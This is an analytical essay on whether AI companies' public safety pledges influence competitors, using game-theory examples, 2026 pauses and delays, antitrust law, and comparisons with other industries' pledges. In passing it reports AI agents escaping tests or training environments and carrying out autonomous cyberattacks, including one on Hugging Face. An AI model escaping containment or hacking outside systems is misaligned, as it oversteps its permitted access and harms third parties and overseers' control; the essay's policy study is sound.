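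A conditional pledge works better. The company promises to pace as long as the rival does, and to race otherwise. A rival that knows about the pledge and believes it gets 3 by pacing and 1 by racing, so it paces. A rival that never hears about the pledge expects the company to race, which would give it 0 for pacing and 1 for racing. It therefore races, the company races in response, and the pledge has no effect.

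Only the rival needs to see the pledge, so a private letter would inform it as well as a public website. But the rival also has to believe the pledge, which is harder. Once the rival is pacing, the company's payoff would be 4 if it raced and only 3 if it kept its word. The pledge is therefore credible only if breaking it would bring a penalty greater than 1, which a wider audience might impose.

The company also has to find out what the rival is doing. Let q be the chance, in the rival's view, that the company is sincere, and let m be the chance that the company would notice the rival racing. An insincere company races whatever happens. Pacing then gives the rival 3q on average. Racing gives it 4 if the company is sincere but doesn't notice, and 1 otherwise, which comes to 1 + 3q(1 − m). The rival paces when

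q × m > 1/3

If the rival thinks the company is 60% likely to be sincere and 50% likely to notice, the product is 0.3 and the rival races. Raising either probability to 70% would change its decision.

A third company might ignore the pledge and overtake the other two while they pace. Each one's payoff from pacing could then fall from 3 to below 1, in which case no pledge between the two would help.

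### Seeing conduct as well as words

The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that committing first can become worthless if others see the commitment even slightly imperfectly. In his example, a leader chooses S or C, and then a follower also chooses S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
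| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower always does best by matching the leader. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader gets 5 by playing S and 4 by playing C, so it plays S.

Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's choice one time in a hundred. If everyone expects the leader to play S, a follower that sees C will assume it has misread the choice and play S anyway. But the leader can then switch to C without provoking a response and collect 6, so it would not play S as expected. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomizes, is for both to play C. The leader gets 4 and loses the whole advantage of moving first. The same is true if the follower misreads the choice one time in a million.

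Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this depends on assuming that players don't randomize. Suppose the follower misreads the leader's move 10% of the time. In one equilibrium, the leader plays S 90% of the time, and the follower always plays S after seeing S and plays it 37.5% of the time after seeing C. Because the leader sometimes plays C, the follower can no longer dismiss a sighting of C as a mistake. The leader gets 4.875 on average, which approaches 5 as mistakes become rarer. Van Damme and Hurkens also give reasons to expect players to settle on this equilibrium. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested a similar game in a laboratory in 2000 and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

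Slightly imperfect observation is therefore less damaging than Bagwell suggested, but his reasoning still shows a danger for AI companies. If a company is sure that its rival is pacing itself as promised, it may explain away signs to the contrary, and the rival can then race without provoking a response. To avoid this, competitors need to see each other's conduct as well as their promises, and to take what they see seriously. They can see a new release within hours, but they can't normally see a training run or how a competitor uses unreleased models in its own research.

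### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three relied on if-then commitments. Anthropic counted this as a success in its 2026 review of its policy.

Anthropic may deserve some of the credit, but others were pushing companies in the same direction. METR was promoting safety frameworks across the industry. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI said then that it was working on something similar. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit. Companies also expected regulation, and having their own frameworks put them in a better position to influence it.

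The summits explain the later frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. The companies that signed at Seoul had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a framework, and at least six of them, counting xAI's draft, published one that month. Anthropic's policy had been public for 17 months by then. But by METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework in December 2025.

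Anthropic may have influenced these companies indirectly. The Seoul commitments asked companies to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Anthropic's 2023 policy has a similar structure, and officials who wanted a template for the whole industry could borrow from it only because it was published. This seems to me the most plausible way that publishing the policy affected competitors, although nobody can say how different the Seoul text would have been without it.

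Safeguards are better evidence of a response than documents, because they take more effort. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, treated it as High risk in biology and added protections of its own. But OpenAI had already warned that its models were approaching that level. The two companies' models had similar abilities, so both may have faced the same risk at about the same time.

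Competitors don't seem to follow every time a company drops a safety commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and six months later OpenAI paused some of its training.

### Clauses about competitors

Under some frameworks, a company's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

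This resembles a conditional pledge, because OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a competitor goes without them. But it is a weak threat, because OpenAI says only that it *may* respond, and promises to remain more careful than the competitor even if it does. In the two-company example, a rival that raced would then get between 1 and 4, so it would race if it expected more than 3.

OpenAI has a good reason for making the threat weak. Carrying out a strong threat would mean releasing dangerous models to punish a competitor, and the public would suffer most of the harm.

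By contrast, Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy, roughly speaking, commits the company to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it has a significant lead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

The promise to match competitors could encourage them to act first. A company that adds an expensive safeguard would know that Anthropic has to bear a similar cost, so it would lose less ground. The promise to delay gives competitors much less reason to slow down. It lapses when Anthropic loses its lead, so a rival can end the delay by catching up, which gives it a strong reason to race while Anthropic waits.

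Each company also decides for itself whether its condition has been met. OpenAI judges whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, and Anthropic judges whether it is ahead. A competitor that can't predict those judgments has little reason to change its plans because of them. The clauses may therefore help a company loosen its own commitments more than they influence competitors.

### The pauses of summer 2026

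The best evidence on how competitors respond comes from the second half of 2026, when several companies said they wanted to slow down.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also reported autonomous hacks, though their models had been given internet access, on purpose or by mistake. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published the same month, observed that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. The statement didn't commit either company to slowing down.

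On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the companies had swapped their usual roles. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". In the two-company example, the rival keeps racing after a unilateral pledge like this one.

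The safeguards also required a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to improve its models.

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks. Anthropic attributed the pause to its own incidents in late July, so it may not have been following OpenAI. If it paused soon after those incidents, its pause was already under way when OpenAI announced one. In that case, OpenAI had to decide whether to slow down without knowing that its main competitor had done so, and Anthropic's pause couldn't have influenced the decision.

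Others explained the pauses differently. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that the employees' statement had worked. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Both explanations attribute the pauses to employees, who were already watching, rather than to competitors. The accidents alone might also have been enough to cause the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

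### Nine hours in September

On the morning of September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would take the first step alone, by admitting embedded evaluators. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

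Competitors responded to Amodei's essay the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m., and Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

None of the competitors gave anything up by endorsing pacing. Each could still keep racing, and a company that planned to race would have been glad to encourage the others to slow down. David Sacks, the former Trump administration official, made a similar point that night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace voluntarily and wrote that if they didn't, people would know the essay was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the leading companies.

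One endorsement did lead to action. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Two months later, in November, OpenAI announced its four outside assessors. This is probably the clearest case of one AI company matching another's specific public commitment. However, OpenAI had already brought in outside reviewers after the Hugging Face attack, so it may have been planning something similar anyway. Giving a few assessors desks and laptops is also far cheaper than delaying a model.

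OpenAI slowed down again in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. It later said that it had done so "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) links the pause to the escape, which is a much more obvious cause than Amodei's essay. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House accord, which set no limit on the pace of development.

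### The November delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for catching misuse improved, and restricted internal use of one model. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

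Unlike the summer pauses, the delay didn't follow an accident. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and newly listed shares can swing widely for many reasons.

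The delay would do much less to postpone danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran it through its model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time.

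The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei argued, in his September essay, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

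These estimates come from one model with very uncertain inputs, but they make the episode a poor test of whether competitors follow an example that requires sacrifice. If the delay changes so little, a rival has little at stake in deciding whether to copy it.

OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and wrote that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. But Constantin points out that they didn't say who would check compliance, what would happen to a company that ignored a limit, or where the first limit should be, so competitors have no specific limit to match.

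By December 5, no competitor appears to have announced a matching delay. Five days is a short time to rearrange a training schedule, so this isn't strong evidence that none will. Still, the two-company example gives little reason to expect one. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its own safety work fell behind, but it didn't make the delay depend on what anyone else did.

| Public step | What competitors said | What competitors did |
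|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Anthropic had said it needed no pause | Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own, which may have started earlier |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Altman promised to follow | OpenAI announced four outside assessors |
| Amodei's call for pacing | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it | OpenAI paused some work after another escape |
| Anthropic's November delay | OpenAI proposed shared limits | No matching delay by December 5 |

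### Competing for recruits

Amodei gives a different account, in which a promise influences competitors through recruiting. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

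This would change the payoffs in the two-company example. If a company that races while the other paces loses recruits worth 1.5, its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 it would get by pacing. Even an unconditional pledge would then work, because a rival that believes the pledge does better by pacing too. But if neither company makes a credible pledge, both may still race, since pacing alone still has a payoff of 0.

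A rival may adopt the same safety practice to compete for recruits, but only if recruits know about the practice. This is a reason to make a commitment public instead of sending it to the rival in a letter. The effect also depends on how much recruits care. To attract a few good researchers, a rival might admit outside evaluators, but it probably wouldn't delay a model for a year.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this claim, and Amodei doesn't name the practices or companies that changed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates will cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead by example, which pushes others to race too. If he is right, competitors may be responding more to Anthropic's models than to its safety commitments.

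### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The two companies in the example could solve their problem with a private agreement. In the United States, that agreement might be illegal.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint delay would restrict what customers can buy, and a court can infer an agreement from letters, meetings and suspiciously similar behavior, even if nobody signed anything. A company can be fined $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

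Good intentions are not much of a defense in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could argue that a shared safety standard improves the product, which courts do take into account. That argument is easier to make for a common test than for an agreement to stop training for six months.

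Agreements to slow research can also break antitrust law, even when they don't fix prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers were holding back a safety technology, so their motives were very different from those behind an AI pause.

A company can lawfully decide on its own to slow down, and a competitor can generally follow if the two haven't agreed to do so. This favors public commitments over private ones. Anthropic can publicly announce a delay and hope that OpenAI follows, but a confidential letter to OpenAI with the same content would look like an offer to agree on a slowdown.

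Conditional pledges carry antitrust risk even when they are made in public. In 2004, executives of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on an earnings call that the company would stop going after its only rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone, and would otherwise return to the price war. The FTC treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A safety pledge would get a more sympathetic hearing than a plan to raise prices. But an unconditional pledge fails in the two-company example, and the pledge that works, "we will pace if you do," has the same structure as Valassis's offer.

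Companies face much less legal risk when they lobby together for a law, because antitrust law largely exempts joint petitions to the government. This may partly explain why the employees asked the government for help in their statement, and why Amodei now proposes legislation. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, but a favorable answer wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

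Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says his company needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right. OpenAI can hire outside assessors or pause its own training without consulting anyone, but agreeing with Anthropic on how long both will pause could violate antitrust law.

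The companies that signed the White House accord still face antitrust risk. The administration is unlikely to prosecute them for holding the regular meetings they agreed to, but a president can't suspend the Sherman Act, and private plaintiffs have four years to sue. A later administration could also take a different view of what the companies discussed at those meetings. Only Congress could give them a reliable exemption, and in return it could require them to publish any agreement.

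## What pledges in other industries show

AI companies' safety promises are recent, and too few to calculate a meaningful success rate. In some other industries, hundreds of companies have made similar pledges with the same deadline, and researchers and campaigners have counted how many kept them. Some of these pledges were public but carried no penalty. Others had arbitrators, an insurer or a regulator behind them, and one of the more successful programs kept its results secret.

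### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

During the 2010s, many companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, tracked 1,041 of these companies through their reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from either its own operations or the energy it bought.

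By their count, 633 companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without meeting them. The airline Finnair is one example. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target had disappeared from its financial statements by the time it was due, and that the company had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

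Some of the 320 companies that dropped a target had replaced it with a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues could use companies' own data to check the dropped targets that covered total emissions, and 63% of the companies with such targets would have missed them. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 companies would have missed their targets, including those that reported doing so. That is more than three times the number that reported it.

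The researchers found news coverage of only three of the 88 missed targets, and none of the dropped ones. The three companies covered (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) had all admitted the miss in their own sustainability reports. Only 26 of the 88 misses were disclosed this way. Journalists were apparently relying on companies to report their own failures, so companies that kept quiet about a miss were less likely to face press coverage than those that admitted it.

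Missing a target had no significant effect on companies' share prices, environmental ratings or media coverage, or on the number of shareholder proposals they faced. Announcing a target had improved their ratings and the tone of their coverage, so a company could gain from making the promise and lose almost nothing by breaking it. The exceptions were FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose failures made headlines. FedEx's shares fell 4% and Kraft Heinz's fell 6% relative to what the overall market's movement would predict, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if breaking a public promise hurts a company when people notice, and they usually don't notice.

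Companies in countries with a freer press met their targets 65% of the time, compared with 54% elsewhere. But where governments required environmental disclosure, 34% of companies dropped their targets, compared with 22% where they didn't. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. These countries differ in many other ways, so the disclosure rules may not be the cause. Still, the pattern resembles the earlier model's prediction for AI companies, in which better monitoring led a company to revise its promise instead of keeping it.

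The study's 61% figure doesn't show how much of the reduction in emissions was due to the public promises. Companies choose their own targets, and many would have cut their emissions anyway as equipment improved and electricity got cleaner.

### Companies that keep their targets quiet

Some companies set climate targets but avoid talking about them, a practice known as greenhushing. The climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022, and nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets didn't plan to publicize them beyond the minimum. A company that advertises a target invites accusations of greenwashing, and in the United States it may also anger politicians who oppose climate policy.

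No study appears to have followed these companies to see whether they meet their targets. The closest evidence comes from companies that stopped reporting on their targets. If 63% of the companies that dropped targets for total emissions would have missed them, the other 37% met theirs without taking credit. A company's silence about a target therefore suggests that it missed the target, but isn't reliable evidence that it did.

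Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* found that the number of net zero targets was still growing despite political backlash, and that rollbacks "remain the exception." The report can't include targets that companies never announced, so it can't show how often companies abandon them.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

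The codes were public but didn't say how much a company had to reduce its pollution. Each member set its own goals, graded its own progress and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the program's first decade.

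*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program worked. The study didn't need to rely on what the association said, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. King and Lenox collected data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and its part of the industry.

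Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved no faster than other companies, and in some tests they improved more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were more confident that the program hadn't helped than that it had done harm. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the decline sped up after 1990 because of companies outside the program.

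King and Lenox's explanation is that membership worked as a "smoke screen." Before the program, each company responded to criticism in its own way, so outsiders could learn something about a company from its response. Once the program began, careful and careless companies could all point to the same code. The White House accord on AI could have a similar effect, because it lets six companies with quite different safety practices claim the same commitment.

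Later research on the program is mixed. One comparison, which ran to 2001, found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants owned by other companies. Another found that membership sharply reduced accidents, which is plausible because an accident at a member's plant makes the news, while slightly higher routine emissions don't.

The association eventually tightened the program. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by saying that the old codes had been replaced and that a new security program required outside verification. The association later made members hire outside auditors to certify their management systems too. This certification checks whether a company has procedures and follows them, so a plant could pass and still pollute more than its neighbors.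 The outside reviews that Anthropic's policy requires have the same limit.

### Cage-free eggs

Over 2,700 food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, mostly under pressure from animal welfare groups. These promises are unusually easy to understand, and the groups that won them have kept monitoring the companies.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of those groups, reports that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024 (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The figure, which covers 1,147 companies, is far better than the one for climate targets, but the campaigners compile it from information the companies supply. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains that a pledge counts as fulfilled once the company announces that it has switched. A commenter on the forum post *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* also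 points out that the rate counts companies instead of hens, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a giant supermarket.

This matters because the biggest buyers had later deadlines and have done worse. More than 1,000 pledges fell due in 2025, including those of many American supermarkets, which sell over half the country's eggs. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that Walmart, Kroger and Target backed away from their promises, and that Albertsons and Marriott quietly removed the goal of reaching 100%. Bollard and Buckland work for a foundation that funds animal welfare campaigns, but they have good reasons to criticize the companies' excuses. Cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more per dozen to produce. Target charged $1.70 more for them in Chicago, but in Michigan, which bans caged eggs, it sold them for the same price as caged eggs in Chicago.

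Even so, the share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 13% to 45% in a decade. State laws caused part of that increase, since several states ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. Campaigners helped pass those laws as well as winning the pledges, so it is very hard to separate the effects of the laws from those of the pledges.

The same company's progress on cage-free eggs can differ widely between regions. Costco's eggs are 97% cage-free in the United States but only 21% in Canada, according to Retail Insider. Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release based on company reports, lists ten companies that promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 and haven't confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG says 99% of its American hotels comply with its commitment, but none of its hotels in Greater China do. Unilever reports being 100%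 cage-free in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania, and has said it will end its global commitment.

Each of these companies made one public promise and kept it where laws, suppliers and campaigners made that easier. Supply is a problem in some countries, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Hilton reports that its managed hotels have reached 100% in the Philippines and more than 95% in Thailand and Malaysia.

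Campaigners can also punish a company for revising a promise. At the end of 2024, Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, moved its deadline for going cage-free from 2025 to 2032. Activists protested at its headquarters near Amsterdam and bought Super Bowl advertisements in New England. In March 2026, as Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026) recounts, the company agreed to report its progress every year and set interim goals. The goals are 75% in 2026 and 85% in 2028, according to the Humane World Action Fund (2026). The company kept the 2032 deadline, so after a year of effort the campaigners had a promise that was easier to check but due seven years later than the original.

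### Factory safety in Bangladesh

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands responded with two agreements.

More than 200 brands, many of them European, eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international unions. It covered about 1,600 factories. Inspectors published their findings and the required repairs for each factory, and brands had to help ensure that factories could afford the repairs. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it didn't meet its obligations.

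Walmart, Gap and about two dozen other companies, mostly North American, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. It also inspected factories and required repairs, but unions weren't parties to it and couldn't take a brand to arbitration.

In 2016 the unions used their power to bring arbitration cases against two brands, and both settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to fix its suppliers' factories. Because the arbitration was confidential, the public never learned either brand's name. This penalty therefore worked without public shaming, even though the promise itself was public.

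The Accord's stronger terms didn't produce an obviously better result. By the end of its first five-year term in 2018, it reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the problems found in the first inspections. The Alliance, which closed that December, reported 93%. The two programs counted differently and covered different factories, but these figures give no reason to conclude that the Alliance's weaker agreement failed.

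One reason may be that both programs penalized factories the same way. A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every brand in the program, and the Alliance cut off more than 170 factories. The Accord's extra enforcement applied to the brands, which may have needed it less while the Rana Plaza collapse was fresh in people's minds.

The Accord's public reports also let labor groups check the Alliance's claims. In 2016 the groups looked at 175 factories that belonged to both programs, using the Accord's reports because the Alliance published less about individual repairs. They found that the Alliance was describing many factories as on track when repairs were still overdue, including work to add missing fire exits. If the Accord had kept its reports confidential, the Alliance's figures would have been much harder to question.

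### Secret grades for nuclear plants

The best case for private commitments is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

INPO sends a team of experts to each plant roughly every two years and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the utilities' chief executives do. Rees describes an annual meeting where the head of INPO went through the results with all the chief executives, so those with the worst plants had to sit there while their peers heard how badly they were doing. A poor grade also costs money, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

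Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. Rees considers INPO highly successful, though it wasn't solely responsible for the decline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities make more money when their reactors keep running.

The public can't see the grades, but some of those who could punish a bad plant can. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet," and King and Lenox note that INPO has twice shown the NRC an assessment of a plant. In one of those cases, the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

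The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed help from the regulator, the NRC. INPO criticized the plant's management for years, but embarrassment in front of other chief executives wasn't enough to bring change. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

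Secrecy also makes INPO's failures hard to see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the top of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

### What publicity added

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Text public? | Compliance public? | Penalty | Outcome |
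|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate targets for 2020 | Yes | Partly, as reported by companies | Almost none | 61% met, 8% missed, 31% dropped |
| Quiet climate targets | Barely or not at all | Rarely | Almost none | Unknown |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | No, though the law made emissions public | Expulsion, never used | Members cut emissions no faster than others |
| Cage-free eggs | Yes | Partly, as reported by companies | Campaigns, and state laws in some places | 92% of pledges due by 2024 reported as kept, but large supermarkets missed 2025 |
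| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes, for each factory | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | About 85% of initial problems fixed by 2018 |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Yes | In less detail | Lost orders for factories | 93% fixed by its own count |
| INPO | Partly | No, but peers know the grades | Peer pressure, insurance costs and the NRC | Far fewer emergency shutdowns |

The cases differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of publicity. Still, publishing a promise did little on its own. Climate targets and Responsible Care were both public, and companies that fell short faced almost no consequences. Companies did better on cage-free pledges, which campaigners monitored, at least until the expensive ones came due.

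INPO is evidence against the view that a commitment must be public to constrain behavior. It only partly supports the view that a private commitment can do so, because a utility couldn't leave the NRC's jurisdiction. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and need a clear and impartial check on compliance. INPO has expert inspectors and a regulator behind it, whereas Responsible Care started with no outside check and no real prospect of expulsion.

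Publicity was most useful when it included enough detail about compliance for outsiders to check. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law had made every plant's emissions public, and the labor groups in Bangladesh could use one program's reports to challenge another. In both cases the useful information came from outside the organization being checked. Most of what the public knows about AI companies' compliance comes from the companies themselves, so their commitments are closer to the climate targets in this respect.

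### How AI differs

There are far fewer frontier AI companies than food companies or chemical manufacturers. That should help, since a few journalists and watchdogs can follow them all, and their chief executives could meet in one room, as the nuclear industry's do. But each broken promise also matters much more. If 8% of food companies keep buying caged eggs, the other 92% have still helped a lot of hens. If one AI company in twelve releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, the restraint of the other eleven may achieve little.

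AI also changes much faster. The definition of a cage didn't change between 2015 and 2025, so a company that moved its deadline couldn't claim that the definition was outdated. An AI company can honestly say that a test it wrote a year earlier is outdated, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Campaigners also can't spend a year organizing against a retreat, as they did with Ahold Delhaize, because the model in question may be obsolete by then.

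Compliance is also harder to measure for AI. Evaluators have nothing as clear to check as whether a factory has a fire exit or how many emergency shutdowns a reactor has had. INPO's teams could draw on decades of experience with reactors, while an AI evaluator may be looking at a kind of system that has existed for only a few weeks.

The largest difference is probably how much a company can gain by breaking its promise. Supermarkets abandoned their pledges over eggs that cost 19 cents more per dozen to produce, which suggests that even a small saving can be enough reason to break one. In the 1980s, most utilities were regional monopolies whose prices the state regulated, so they had little reason to cheat each other. A utility that ran its reactors carelessly couldn't take its neighbor's customers, so utilities could share their best methods without losing business. AI companies compete for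 the same customers, and many of their leaders believe being first could be worth an enormous amount.

As with the utilities, a disaster at one AI company could bring strict regulation for all, so each has a reason to care how carefully the others behave. But Bhopal gave chemical companies the same reason, and the program they created didn't make its members cut pollution any faster. Utilities also had a regulator that could close their plants, and they had little to gain from taking risks that their neighbors avoided. AI companies in the United States have no such regulator, and they have more to gain from taking risks that their competitors avoid.

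## How outsiders could verify a public or a private commitment

Outsiders can learn from a published framework that a safety promise exists and what it says, but not whether the company is keeping it. If the promise is secret, they can learn these three things only from documents the company reveals later or from current or former insiders.

The table shows how far four tools could help outsiders verify a secret promise. For a published promise, only the last column matters. A hash commitment is a published fingerprint of a text that stays secret for now.

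| Tool | Does the promise exist? | What does it say? | Is the company keeping it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Yes, once the company reveals the text | Yes, once the company reveals the text | No help |
| Compliance review | Yes, if the reviewer may disclose it | Usually not | Partly, for the period and records the reviewer saw |
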